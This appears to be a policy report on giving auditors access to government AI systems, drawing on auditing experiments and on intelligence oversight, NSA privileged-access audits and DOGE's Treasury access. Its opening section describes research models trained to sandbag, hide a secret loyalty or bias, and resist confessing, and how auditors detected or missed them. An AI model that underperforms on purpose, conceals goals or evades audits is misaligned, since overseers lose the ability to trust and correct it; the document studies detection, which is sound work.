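Tools that read or changed the models' internals gave mixed results. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The honesty tool did the most harm, because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. Internals sometimes supplied a decisive clue. For one group of models with a hidden bias about AI regulation, a tool that lists the concepts active inside a model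 raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16, though the agent succeeded in 15 with either of two query tools. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These findings weaken the claim that auditors always do better with the weights, but they do not overturn the result of the Anthropic game. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and human experts might make better use of the internals. The successful queries also involved writing the model's side of the conversation, which most chat accounts do not allow. A ministry that hosts its own model could give an auditor an account with this ability without giving access to the weights. If a vendor hosts the model, the ministry would need to require such an account in the contract.

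### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested access to training data separately in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Audits that could only query the model detected no hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did flag planted examples, but the samples were tiny. In one, the monitor gave its highest concern rating to seven conversations, five of them planted. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker might disguise the examples.

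Even when auditors knew whom the model favoured, their best method exposed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts. A tip from a staff member about who might benefit could still give an auditor a lead that queries alone would not.

A ministry can easily act on the finding about data. If it trains a model further on its own forms and case files, it can keep every example and let the auditor read them without giving the auditor access to the weights. The examples may contain personal information, so they need protection as well. The ministry usually cannot provide the vendor's original training data because it does not hold it.

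### Reading the weights, altering a copy and altering the live system

Casper and colleagues define white-box access in a way that combines powers a ministry should keep separate. Reading the weights and internal signals is inspection access, because it doesn't change the model. Training the model or adjusting its signals does change it, but an auditor can do this to a copy that no official uses. Making the same change to the live system is administrative access, because it affects the answers every official receives.

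The UK game is the best evidence that auditors sometimes need more than read access. The blue team missed one sandbagging model at first and recognised it only after training it. But the auditors in all these experiments worked on research models. None had power over a system in use, so the experiments show neither that auditors need such power nor that it would be useless.

A copy of the live model is probably enough for an auditor. If it has the same weights, instructions, tools and inputs, it should behave the same way, and the auditor will learn as much from training it. Experimenting on the live model would also do harm. For example, using the honesty tool in AuditBench on a live model would have given officials false confessions along with their case summaries.

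The auditor must still check that the copy matches the live system. This requires the digital fingerprint of the running weights and permission to read the live instructions, filters and tool settings. The auditor can also send the same questions to both, using an ordinary account on the live system, and compare the answers. None of this involves changing the live system, and an administrator can repair any fault the audit finds.

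Altered copies also carry risks. The UK team trained its models to stop refusing harmful requests, hoping this would bring out hidden abilities. None of the sandbagging models performed better, and scores on most tests fell. A ministry that repeated the experiment would have to guard a copy with weakened safeguards until someone deleted it.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to allow deep tests without letting the weights leave the developer's servers. Auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They can also work remotely, through software that runs their tests on the model but does not let them download it, though some internal readings may still allow a person to reconstruct the weights. Or auditors can write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. This exposes the least, but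 whoever runs the tests sees them in advance and controls the results, so it would be a poor choice for an auditor who suspects the ministry's own administrators.

### Planted behaviours and cooperative hosts

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, because a short course of extra training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's internal signals. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, methods for reading the internals did unrealistically well on the models with a secret word. They corrected this by mixing unrelated conversations into the training.

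Planted behaviours may also be harder to find. The UK red team directly trained its models to underperform, so they did not need to write out a plan that an auditor could read. A model that had to reason in writing about when to underperform might reveal its plan. Apart from the Anthropic game, the experiments used openly available models, most of them considerably smaller than the frontier models that governments now buy, and nobody knows how well the results apply to those larger models.

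The human auditors were few and highly skilled. The UK game had a single blue team, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from it. An inspector general's office may have nobody who can build a probe or train a model. It could use an AI agent, but the one in AuditBench failed in roughly two in five investigations even with its best tool.

No experiment included a hostile agency. The rules of the UK game required the red team to hand over the models it had built, and a referee enforced those rules. A ministry with something to hide could give the auditor a clean copy, withhold the incriminating training examples or delay the audit until it had replaced the model. An auditor could therefore have full access to a set of weights and still never examine the model that officials had been using. An evaluator inside the executive might also hesitate to challenge it.

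## Intelligence overseers and inspectors general who enter secret systems

An auditor who suspects the agency under audit cannot rely on a copy of the AI system that the agency supplies. Several governments have decades of experience giving overseers direct access to the computers of their intelligence services. Norway's parliament elects the EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian initials for intelligence, surveillance and security. The Netherlands has a review committee called the CTIVD. In the United Kingdom, a senior judge serves as Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The United States places an inspector general inside each large agency, including the intelligence agencies.

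The statutes and annual reports of these bodies are good evidence of what access they hold and what faults they have found, but not of how many faults they missed. The inspected services also help decide which findings are too secret to publish, and in Norway the committee must accept their decision on classification.

### How the overseers look inside

Norway's Oversight Act, reprinted in the EOS Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), lets the committee demand access to the administration's "archives and registers, premises, installations and facilities of all kinds". The same right covers companies that help the services with their intelligence work, presumably including any vendor that hosts an AI model for them. The committee searches the services' systems itself and does not tell them what it searched for. The NSA, by contrast, must inform an American agency's chief information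 officer before it examines the agency's systems for weaknesses. At least two of the committee's seven members must normally attend an inspection, so a dishonest member would rarely be alone during one.

CTIVD oversees two services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. It has direct access to all of their relevant information and systems, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Its staff read policies, stored messages and other documents, then ask the services' employees to explain what they have found, because records rarely show why somebody made an entry. Employees must answer, under oath if CTIVD requires it. CTIVD can also assign work to outside experts, so it could hire someone who knows how to test an AI model.

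The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires officials to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner the documents and information the Commissioner needs, and to assist with inspections, which can include providing access to equipment and systems. The Act therefore allows, but does not require, a login or an on-site workstation. American inspectors general have a right to all records and other material available to their agency that relate to the programmes they oversee. They usually ask the agency for the records, or for an account on the system that holds them.

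An inspector with the legal right to examine any system may still not know which ones to examine. In 2019 MI5, the British domestic security service, told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner that it had been breaking the rules on storing intercepted data in one of its computer environments. The Commissioner already had the legal power to inspect that environment, and people inside MI5 had known about the problem for some years. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully.

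None of these bodies needs administrative access. The Norwegian committee may criticise a service and propose improvements, but the Act forbids it to instruct the service. A temporary Dutch law that took effect in July 2024 made CTIVD's judgments binding on the services in certain matters, including how much longer they may use a bulk dataset and what technical risks they run when hacking. CTIVD did not have this oversight fully in place until October 2025 and says it still has little experience of it. In the UK, the Commissioner's fellow judges must approve many surveillance warrants before the services can use them. These powers limit what a service may do, but the service's own staff make any changes to its computers.

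### Clearance and the overseers' own computers

Members and staff of Norway's EOS Committee need the highest Norwegian and NATO security clearances. Parliament's administration grants them, and parliament's presidium hears appeals. This keeps the decision away from the services the committee oversees, which could otherwise end an awkward inspection by withdrawing an inspector's clearance. It also avoids a conflict of interest, because the committee inspects the offices that clear everybody else. Sitting members of parliament and people who have worked for the services cannot join the committee. The rules do not stop a committee member from joining the government, and the chair left in February 2025 to become minister of justice.

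The other countries also vet the people they let in. Even the outside academics who advise CTIVD have passed a level A security investigation. The British Commissioner's inspectors go through Developed Vetting, the check for people who regularly handle top-secret material. American inspectors general and their staff need clearance for the material they examine, just as the agency's own employees do.

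Attackers have reason to target an overseer's own computers, as the intrusion into the American bank regulator's email showed, especially if the overseer takes away copies of files. Searching the files inside the service's systems avoids much of this risk, but the overseer's notes, drafts and correspondence still need protection.

CTIVD can use the IT services of the Dutch prime minister's ministry, General Affairs. This separates its computers from the interior and defence ministries, which are responsible for the two services, but not from the government as a whole. In the UK, the Home Secretary, who also signs warrants for MI5, must provide the Commissioner with whatever equipment and facilities the Home Secretary considers necessary. American agency heads must provide their inspectors general with offices, equipment and communications. If an inspector general's office uses the agency's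 network, the network's administrators may be able to read emails about an investigation into themselves.

### Refusal, delay and suspension

Norway has an unusual procedure for objections to an inspection. The oversight committee's decisions on what to see are binding, but the service's staff can have a reasoned protest recorded in the minutes, and its head can protest as well. The committee must include these protests in its annual report, so the service can make its case to parliament without delaying the inspection.

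The EOS Committee's access nevertheless has three limits. The first is that it cannot inspect "particularly sensitive information", which covers the identities of human sources and some operations abroad. Parliament created this exception in 1999 and upheld it in 2017, but never wrote it into the Oversight Act, so anyone reading only the Act would think the committee could see everything. The committee receives regular updates on how much material falls into the category, and can inspect material once it leaves the category.

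The committee also cannot demand the internal documents of ministries. It could inspect an AI system at the intelligence service, but probably not a minister's conversations with a chatbot. In a crisis or war, a ministry can suspend some or all of the oversight until parliament decides otherwise, but it must notify parliament at once. This notice is important because there is more to oversee when the executive has just taken on emergency powers.

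The British Act gives the services no general right to refuse, but it requires the Commissioner not to prejudice national security or jeopardise an operation. A service can argue that an inspection would do either, and the Commissioner decides whether to accept the argument.

Some American agency heads can stop an inspection. The defence secretary may prohibit the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans if the secretary judges this necessary for national security. Congress must then receive an explanation. The director of national intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and must inform the intelligence committees of Congress within seven days of using it. The defence secretary could therefore stop an audit of an AI system that plans military operations.

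Shortages of office space and staff can also delay overseers, even when no one refuses their requests. In 2022 the Dutch government promised CTIVD ten extra posts, but CTIVD lacked office space and could fill only a few until it moved into a second building in April 2025. Its complaints department was short of investigators and did not start preparing investigations into whistleblowers' reports until late 2025.

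| Overseer | How it sees records | Clearance | Who can refuse or delay | Its own computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOS Committee | Its own searches in the services' systems | Highest level, from parliament's administration | The intelligence service, for particularly sensitive material; a ministry, in crisis or war | Subject to state rules on protected documents |
| CTIVD | Direct access to the services' systems | Security investigation; level A for outside advisers | The annual report mentions no right to refuse | IT services available from the prime minister's ministry |
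| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Documents and system access on demand | Developed Vetting for inspectors | No general right; the Commissioner must avoid harming operations | Equipment from the Home Secretary |
| US inspectors general | Records or accounts that the agency supplies | As the material requires | Some agency heads, who must answer to Congress | Equipment from the agency |

### The American dispute over "all records"

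The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies' programmes. In 2010 lawyers at the FBI, which belongs to the Justice Department, began to argue that there were exceptions to this access. Other laws restricted who could see wiretap recordings, grand jury testimony and consumer credit reports, and none of those laws clearly gave the department's inspector general access.

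FBI staff therefore went through files before handing them over and held back the restricted material until the department's leaders gave permission. This let the department decide what the inspector general reviewing it could see, and although its leaders generally gave permission, the inspector general had to wait for it.

In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that the three secrecy laws allowed the department to share the material for many of the inspector general's reviews, but not all. It found that the general wording of the 1978 Act was not clear enough to override the specific restrictions in those laws.

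The argument for this reading was serious. Grand jury secrecy protects witnesses, and also suspects whom prosecutors never charge, and courts are often reluctant to assume that a general law cancels a specific one. But under the opinion, someone in the department had to decide, file by file, whether a review qualified. Agencies could also look for other secrecy laws that might support the same argument.

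Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law in December 2016. It entitles inspectors general to timely access to all their agencies' records, despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access. An agency can therefore no longer rely on a general secrecy rule to withhold records. The same wording would help an AI auditor, since a ministry's lawyers could probably find a privacy, secrecy or procurement rule that seems to cover almost any log.

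The 2016 Act gives inspectors general a right of access only to records available to their agency. AI makes this limit a more common problem, because when a vendor hosts the model, the agency may have neither the weights nor the training data. An inspector general can subpoena documents from the company, but may need a court to enforce the subpoena if the company resists.

### The dismissals of January 2025

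On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, citing changing priorities. The president did not give Congress the 30 days' written notice that the law required, or the detailed reasons for each dismissal that Congress had added to the requirement in 2022.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025. In September, Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, the president could send the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

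Throughout these events, the right of access that Congress had restored in 2016 remained in force, unchanged. The offices kept their staff, and acting heads could still demand every record their predecessors could. But an acting head who has seen the president dismiss a predecessor by email may hesitate to open an audit that would embarrass the president. Outsiders cannot count the audits that an inspector general decided not to start, so the effect on oversight is hard to measure.

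The dismissals are a real example of the common superior in the earlier calculations. The inspectors general had one of the strongest access rights in American law, but the only legal barrier to removing them was a notice period.

Other countries make removal harder. Norway's parliament elects the members of the EOS Committee for terms of up to four years. The British Commissioner serves a three-year term, and the government needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament to remove the Commissioner early, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. A government could ignore these rules, as the White House ignored the notice rule. But if the law requires another institution's consent, a court that reinstates an overseer knows the government cannot lawfully repeat the dismissal on its own.

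### Faults in data systems, and the first work on AI

The Norwegian committee's most serious recent finding concerns software. Since October 2023 the Norwegian Intelligence Service has been able to use a system that copies communications crossing the border through fibre-optic cables. The service may keep metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, in bulk for up to 18 months, but it may store the content of messages only for specific targets and with a court's permission. The committee checks what the service collects, what searches it runs and whether it obeys the court's limits, according to the EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage*, submitted to parliament in November 2025.

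The service had been storing the subject lines of emails in bulk along with the metadata, partly because it had bought software that did not fit Norwegian law. It agreed with the EOS Committee that subject lines are content and that storing them was unlawful. The committee had also asked the service to add functions to the system to make oversight easier, but in 2025 the service was already using the system while developers were still working on them. A ministry that buys an AI system could avoid this delay in oversight by requiring a working inspection account before the system is put into use.

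In a smaller case, the service accidentally ran a test on real intercepted data instead of test data. The test targeted only an email address that the service controlled, and collected nothing. The committee called the test unlawful but not serious. Both cases show that inspectors concerned mainly with the law can find faults in how a technical system works.

*Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), by the Dutch committee CTIVD, examines how the two intelligence services handle bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people the services are not investigating. Ministers summarised its findings in their reply of 1 July 2026, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. CTIVD judged the services' logging of which employees had access to which data to be an inadequate safeguard against unauthorised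 use. It also wanted changes to employees' permissions to be easier to trace. If a service doesn't record who looked at a file, an overseer may be unable to find out, even with direct access to every system.

The ministers accepted this recommendation but said the level of detail would depend on what was technically feasible and the work would take time. The services are also building software that will link employees' access to data to the period for which they have permission.

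The Dutch ministers rejected one recommendation outright. CTIVD wanted a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together, because analysts who combine results can learn more about a person than any single dataset reveals. The ministers replied that their rules require a separate assessment of each dataset, and that joint assessment would probably place heavier restrictions on fairly harmless ones. An AI tool that searches many datasets at once would make it easier to combine results, which would strengthen CTIVD's argument.

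Overseers have only begun to examine AI itself. In September 2025 CTIVD announced an exploratory study of how the two Dutch services use AI and automated data analysis. The study will map the uses and estimate their risks, especially to citizens' rights, to help CTIVD decide whether to investigate their lawfulness. CTIVD's annual report gives no results yet. In Norway, the EOS Committee paid particular attention to the Norwegian Intelligence Service's use of AI in 2025. That March it held a public conference on AI and oversight, with speakers including the heads of the Norwegian services and a representative of the British Commissioner's office. The committee's report for 2025 criticises the intelligence service, but none of the criticisms concerns AI. The Dutch and Norwegian reports show that overseers can reach the places where services use AI, but offer no evidence that they could detect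 a hidden behaviour in a model.

### From files to models

Much of what an AI system produces is ordinary records. An overseer could check who edited a system prompt, who holds an administrator's account and what officials asked the model, using the kind of searches the Norwegian committee already runs. Read access to the live system would be enough.

A model's weights are much harder to inspect than a memo, and even the specialists in the UK AI Security Institute's game misjudged most of the models whose weights they had. Few overseers have comparable staff. Members of the Norwegian committee spend about a fifth of their working time on the job, and the chair spends somewhat more. They have a secretariat, but only two of the seven hold their seats for special legal or technological expertise. CTIVD had about 30 people in early 2026. A legal right to the weights would be of little use to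 such a body unless it also hired specialists.

Remedies that work for files may also fail for models. When an overseer finds that a service has stored data unlawfully, the service can delete the data. But if the service has already trained a model on the data, deleting the files does not change the model, and the overseer may not know which models are affected. CTIVD has recommended that the services look into software that traces each piece of data from its source to its final use. The Dutch government agreed to investigate but had reservations about the complexity and the storage required. If the tracing extended to training, it would show an overseer which models to retrain or withdraw.

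Norwegian law requires the committee to review cases mainly after the event, although it can comment on current ones. A later review comes too late to prevent an irreversible act such as copying a model's weights.

The Norwegian and Dutch committees judge whether the services act lawfully, not how effective they are. A model that gives analysts poor summaries might break no law, so neither committee would have a clear reason to test it. A ministry that wants an outside body to check its model's reliability would have to add this to the body's mandate or give the job to someone else.

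The overseers' powers also stop at the border. The Dutch services share data and run operations with foreign partners, but CTIVD complains that it can inspect only the Dutch side. Foreign AI vendors create the same problem, because the original training data, and often the weights, are in another country. The ministry would have to write its overseer's access into the purchase contract.

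## Audits and court records of privileged accounts in United States agencies

Auditors and judges have sometimes checked who actually had administrative access to government computers, and two American cases are unusually well documented. One concerns the NSA after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator rights, took a large collection of classified files. The other concerns the Treasury in early 2025, when two members of DOGE, the Trump administration's efficiency programme, obtained access to the systems that make most federal payments.

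Neither case involves an AI system, so the agencies had no model weights to lose and no model that someone could have trained to pursue a hidden goal. But a ministry would manage access to an AI system through the same kinds of accounts, permissions and logs, and its staff would face similar pressure from their superiors. American auditors use "privileged access" to mean more access than ordinary work on a system requires. The term covers administrators and some people who can read everything on a system but can't change it.

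### The NSA's measures after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, an NSA contractor in Hawaii copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. After the disclosures began in June 2013, the agency drew up a list of security measures, which grew to 40, and called the campaign Secure the Net. It announced a two-person rule for system administrators. In August 2013, Keith Alexander, the agency's director, said it would cut their number by about 90%, mainly by automating their work.

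Congress later required an audit of the campaign. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which the government has since declassified with many passages blacked out. The auditors tested seven of the 40 measures, choosing those that mattered most for controlling privileged access. They visited four sites, including the agency's headquarters and its data centre in Utah, but did not pick them at random, so the findings may not hold for the whole agency.

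| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new model that sorts administrators into tiers of access | Implemented |
| A count of system administrators | Implemented |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| A second stage of authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
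| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

The two-person measure in the audit controlled entry to rooms. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside those rooms, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Controlling entry also does little to restrain an administrator who logs in from elsewhere. Second-stage authentication and monitoring software should have covered those logins, but the agency had not extended the authentication to all its high-risk administrators, and the software did not cover everyone with privileged access.

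In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the agency had reported some measures as complete after only partial progress. In some cases, officials declared a measure finished before writing the internal report that described it.

### Counting the NSA's privileged users

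The NSA recorded that it had finished reducing the number of its privileged users in July 2013. The auditors repeatedly asked how many there were before and after the reduction, but officials could not document either number. The agency had not known how many people held privileged access before the reduction. Officials said they had worked from a manually kept spreadsheet and no longer had it.

According to a senior NSA information officer, the agency "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from a group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. This gave the agency its first usable count of privileged users, but it reported that count as a reduction. The number rose steadily afterwards, at least until May 2016.

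The real figures are secret, but invented ones show the problem. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 1,000 privileged users, cancels their access, and then approves 700 applications to restore it. The agency can announce a 30% cut, but if it actually started with 650 privileged users, it now has 50 more.

The NSA made the same mistake with the people allowed to move data on removable media. Its manually kept list of them had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In January 2014 the agency made them all reapply, received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved people then grew over the next year.

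The public version of the audit doesn't show whether the promised 90% cut in system administrators took place. The counts are redacted, and the audit assesses the reduction for all privileged users, a wider group.

The agency replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that nobody can eliminate the risk from insiders. It called its progress "a good news story". The auditors accepted both points but said the agency should have had a plan with a way to measure results. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after the breach. A ministry that discovered a stolen copy of its model would face the same pressure to announce a cut in administrators before it had counted them.

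### The order for full and prompt access

Whereas NSA officials were trying to reduce access, an executive order that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025 told agencies to expand it. The order created DOGE and told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, quotes two qualifications. Agencies had to provide access only as far as the law allowed, and DOGE had to follow "rigorous data protection standards". A second order, on 20 March 2025, required similar access for any federal official whom the president or an agency head chose to work on waste and fraud.

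Supporters of the policy start from the president's responsibility for the executive branch. In *ACLJ Fights Back Against Rogue Judges in Treasury Data Case*, an article about a brief that the American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, filed in the Treasury case, Sekulow argues that the president must have authority to oversee that branch. Thomas Krause, who led DOGE's team at the Treasury, added a practical reason, citing reports in which GAO had criticised the government's ability to detect fraudulent payments.

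Later evidence supports Krause's concern. A June 2026 audit, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate*, found more than 560,000 payments in two months, worth about $23 billion, with plainly invalid taxpayer numbers. Some would have contained letters or the same digit nine times. The payments were not necessarily wrong, and 98% came from the tax service. But without valid numbers, the Treasury could not check whether the recipients owed the government money.

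The auditors found this by examining a sample of payments and asking the bureau that runs the system to search for more. They did not need the power to change payments. Finding waste mostly requires inspection, so it gives a leader a good reason to demand prompt answers and read access but a weak reason to demand more. Replacing old software, by contrast, eventually requires someone to change the live system. The orders did not separate these purposes and required "access" without specifying whether it meant reading, changing or both.

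The Treasury's security staff wanted to vet the new team's members, train them and limit what each could do, but did not dispute that the team should see the systems. The department's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments, worth over $6 trillion, in the 2025 financial year. Its files include Social Security and bank account numbers. Bureau staff recognised at once that broad access created risks, including insider theft, and wrote precautions into a plan for working with the team. The Treasury secretary approved the plan.

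### Permissions at the Treasury

DOGE's team at the Treasury initially had two members with access. Krause was still chief executive of a software company, and Marko Elez was an engineer who had worked for several of Elon Musk's companies. The bureau gave Krause no account, only "over the shoulder" access, which meant he could ask staff to open a system and show him what was in it. Elez received direct access through a laptop that recorded his activity.

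GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) lists the permissions. It omits the names, but the dates and job titles match the court's account of the two men.

| System | Purpose | Granted in 2025 | What Elez could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Standard Application for Payments | Lets recipients draw money such as grants | 28 January | Read a copy of the source code, but no data |
| Payment Automation Manager | Checks payment files and prepares them for payment | 31 January | Read data and a copy of the source code |
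| Secure Payment System | Lets agencies certify and submit payments | 31 January | Change data until 1 February, then only read it; read a copy of the source code |
| Central Accounting Reporting System | Produces reports on payments | 3 February | Read data that contained no personal information |

The bureau put the source code in a separate environment, where Elez could edit his copy but not publish changes to the live systems. A ministry could do much the same for an engineer who wants to experiment with its AI model.

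The bureau had intended to grant only read access to the Secure Payment System, but the account was mistakenly given the power to change data. Whoever requested the access had switched several times between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last entry before approval was "read/write". The administrator who set up the account followed that entry, and nobody checked the account against the intended permission before activating it.

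In February 2025, Vargas described Elez's resignation and then wrote that the bureau had discovered the error "later". Both audits, which had more time and more records, found that staff corrected it on 1 February, four days before Elez first opened the system. GAO found no sign that he had changed any data. The same error on an AI system could give an inspector administrator access, and a day would be more than enough time to rewrite the system prompt.

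Elez broke a security rule on 30 January when he emailed a file, without approval, to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency. The file contained names and payment amounts for more than 350 people whom the US foreign aid agency had paid. He protected it with a password but put the password in the same email. The bureau rated the disclosure as low risk because the file contained no addresses, birth dates or Social Security numbers.

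Elez resigned on 6 February, and the bureau removed his access the same day. A week later the Treasury changed the appointment of Krause, the head of DOGE's team, and gave him the duties of the official who oversees the bureau. The staff who had set limits on DOGE's access now answered to him. A court had already blocked the team from the systems, so this arrangement was not immediately tested.

### Two audits of the same bureau

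GAO and the Treasury Office of Inspector General examined the same episode and reported very different main findings. GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only five of 14 controls. The inspector general's office judged the access controls "generally adequate" because staff had followed the procedures for 19 of the 20 users it checked.

The results are compatible because the inspector general looked at a group of mostly ordinary users, while GAO concentrated on the one DOGE employee with direct access. The one user for whom the procedures failed had received access before signing the bureau's rules of behaviour, as GAO also found of Elez. Officials said this user had not gone through the normal process for new staff. The bureau's procedures therefore worked in routine cases but failed when a politically important newcomer wanted access quickly.

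GAO's account shows how several small exceptions together weakened the checks on Elez. Bureau staff assumed that he had signed the rules because he already had a laptop, which employees normally receive only after signing. They did not make him complete security training because new users had 60 days to do so, and he left after 16. The Treasury had classed his post as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security, yet it gave him an interim clearance after preliminary checks. The bureau had no rule on how much vetting must be complete before somebody can read all its payment data.

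The automatic controls on Elez's laptop worked better, blocking unauthorized software and a USB device he tried to connect. They did not stop the email, because the bureau had set its filter to check for personal information only in messages leaving the federal government. Staff found the email only when they examined the laptop after he had left.

The inspector general did not count the mistaken permission as a finding, since Elez never used it, but GAO counted it as a weakness, since nothing in the bureau's process would have prevented the mistake. GAO's approach is more useful to a ministry designing its own controls, because the next person to receive such a permission by mistake might use it.

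Critics have sometimes claimed more than the audits found. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said in *GAO report on DOGE payments access 'just the tip of the iceberg'* (2026) that the employee "broke the law" by sending the data. GAO found a breach of the bureau's security rules but did not rule on whether it was a crime. Warren and Wyden (2026), two Democratic senators, wrote to the Treasury secretary that the employee had access for over a year, but GAO's dates show that it lasted less than two weeks.

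The bureau accepted three of GAO's six recommendations and took no clear position on the other three. It argued, for instance, that its exit procedures did not apply to Elez because he was employed by the Treasury rather than the bureau. The Treasury had not given him an exit interview either. The bureau agreed with all nine of the inspector general's recommendations, but the auditors have not yet verified the changes.

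### What each court accepted

Nineteen states sued over the Treasury access on 7 February 2025, because the payment systems hold their bank details. The next day a judge issued an emergency order that limited access to career staff who needed it and had the proper clearance and training. The order shut out every political appointee, which on its face included the Treasury secretary. Three days later the court exempted Senate-confirmed officials while the wider dispute continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*.

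On 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas barred DOGE's team from Treasury systems that held personal or confidential financial information. She found a "realistic danger" of disclosure and criticised the Treasury's "rushed and ad hoc process", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Judge Extends Block on DOGE Access to Treasury Systems*. But she refused the states' request to stop the team from developing ways to halt payments, because the harm the states had shown was the risk to their data. She invited the Treasury to correct its procedures and return to court.

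In April Vargas allowed a new team member, Ryan Wunderly, to have access after the Treasury showed that it had trained and vetted him, hired him properly and taken steps to reduce the risk. In May she declined to end the injunction but allowed other team members access if they met similar conditions. By then her position was close to that of the bureau's own security staff, who held that political appointees could have access if they first went through the checks that the Treasury had rushed in January.

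The government appealed in July 2025. In the *Brief for State Appellees* (2026), the states argued that the appeal had become moot because DOGE had disbanded. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

Other courts sided with the government, usually without deciding whether the access was wise or safe. In Washington, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled in March 2026 against two unions and an advocacy group that had challenged DOGE's access to the same payment systems. She agreed they were entitled to sue but found they had not shown a "final agency action", which the law requires before a court can review this kind of claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026).

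A federal appeals court in Virginia restored DOGE's access at several other agencies in April 2025. Judge Steven Agee wrote that "abstract access to personal information" was not a concrete injury. Judge Julius Richardson thought it easy to imagine that modernising an agency's software would require "administrator-level access", though he said the courts needed more evidence, according to The Jackpot's *Appeals Court Restores DOGE Access to Sensitive Information at US Agencies*. His is the best argument any of these judges made for giving DOGE more than read access. At the Treasury, however, the bureau's plan let an engineer study and edit the software without administering the live system.

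In April 2026 the same appeals court, in a divided ruling, also overturned limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data. The Supreme Court had suspended those limits in June 2025 while the appeal continued. The appeals court held that the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without an early order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026).

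These rulings make the courts an uncertain safeguard for an AI system. Someone who sues over access usually has to show a personal injury, and an official who can secretly read a ministry's chatbot logs may cause no injury that a court recognises. The states in the New York case succeeded partly because they could point to their own bank details. An outsider would find it harder to show an injury from access to model weights, although the theft of those weights could do more damage.

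### Counting, exceptions, logs and departures

The NSA could not count its privileged users because it relied on lists kept by hand. The Treasury could reconstruct Elez's permissions almost to the day because it had kept the requests, account settings and logs. GAO had less success at the National Labor Relations Board, where some accounts no longer existed. A ministry should therefore generate its list of administrators from the AI system itself and keep old versions, so that it knows how many administrators it had before any cut.

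In both cases, staff acted first and completed the controls afterwards, the NSA because of a leak and the Treasury because of a presidential order. Warren and Wyden cite press reports that the Treasury pushed out its top career official, David Lebryk, after he resisted requests for the payment data. Staff who have just seen that are less likely to insist on a signature. A technical control can help them. If software blocks an account until training is complete, a junior official doesn't have to refuse a powerful one, though this helps less if the powerful official can order somebody to switch the control off.

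Krause viewed payment systems that employees had opened under their own accounts, so the logs recorded the employees but not him. The bureau could not give GAO a complete list of what he saw. A ministry could easily overlook the same gap in its own logs. A minister could read an official's chatbot conversations without appearing in the logs by asking an administrator to open them on a screen. To close the gap, the ministry could require the administrator to record who asked and why.

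The bureau closed Elez's accounts promptly when he left but never obtained his signature on the duties that continue after departure. Closing an account does not affect information that has already left the system. The emergency order of February 2025 required people who had lost access to destroy any copies they had downloaded, but a court cannot easily check that they obeyed.

### Undetected misuse and unaudited agencies

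Auditors can find misuse only if it leaves traces. GAO's finding of no evidence that payment data was changed is fairly strong, because the system logged changes and Elez did not open it while he had the ability to make them. The evidence on whether he copied data is weaker. The court record shows that the bureau allowed him to take screenshots, and GAO could not examine the USB device that his laptop had rejected. GAO also could not establish whether he had used the systems from another workplace, so its assessment left out the control on where he could use them. Neither Elez nor Krause had answered GAO's interview requests by the time it published.

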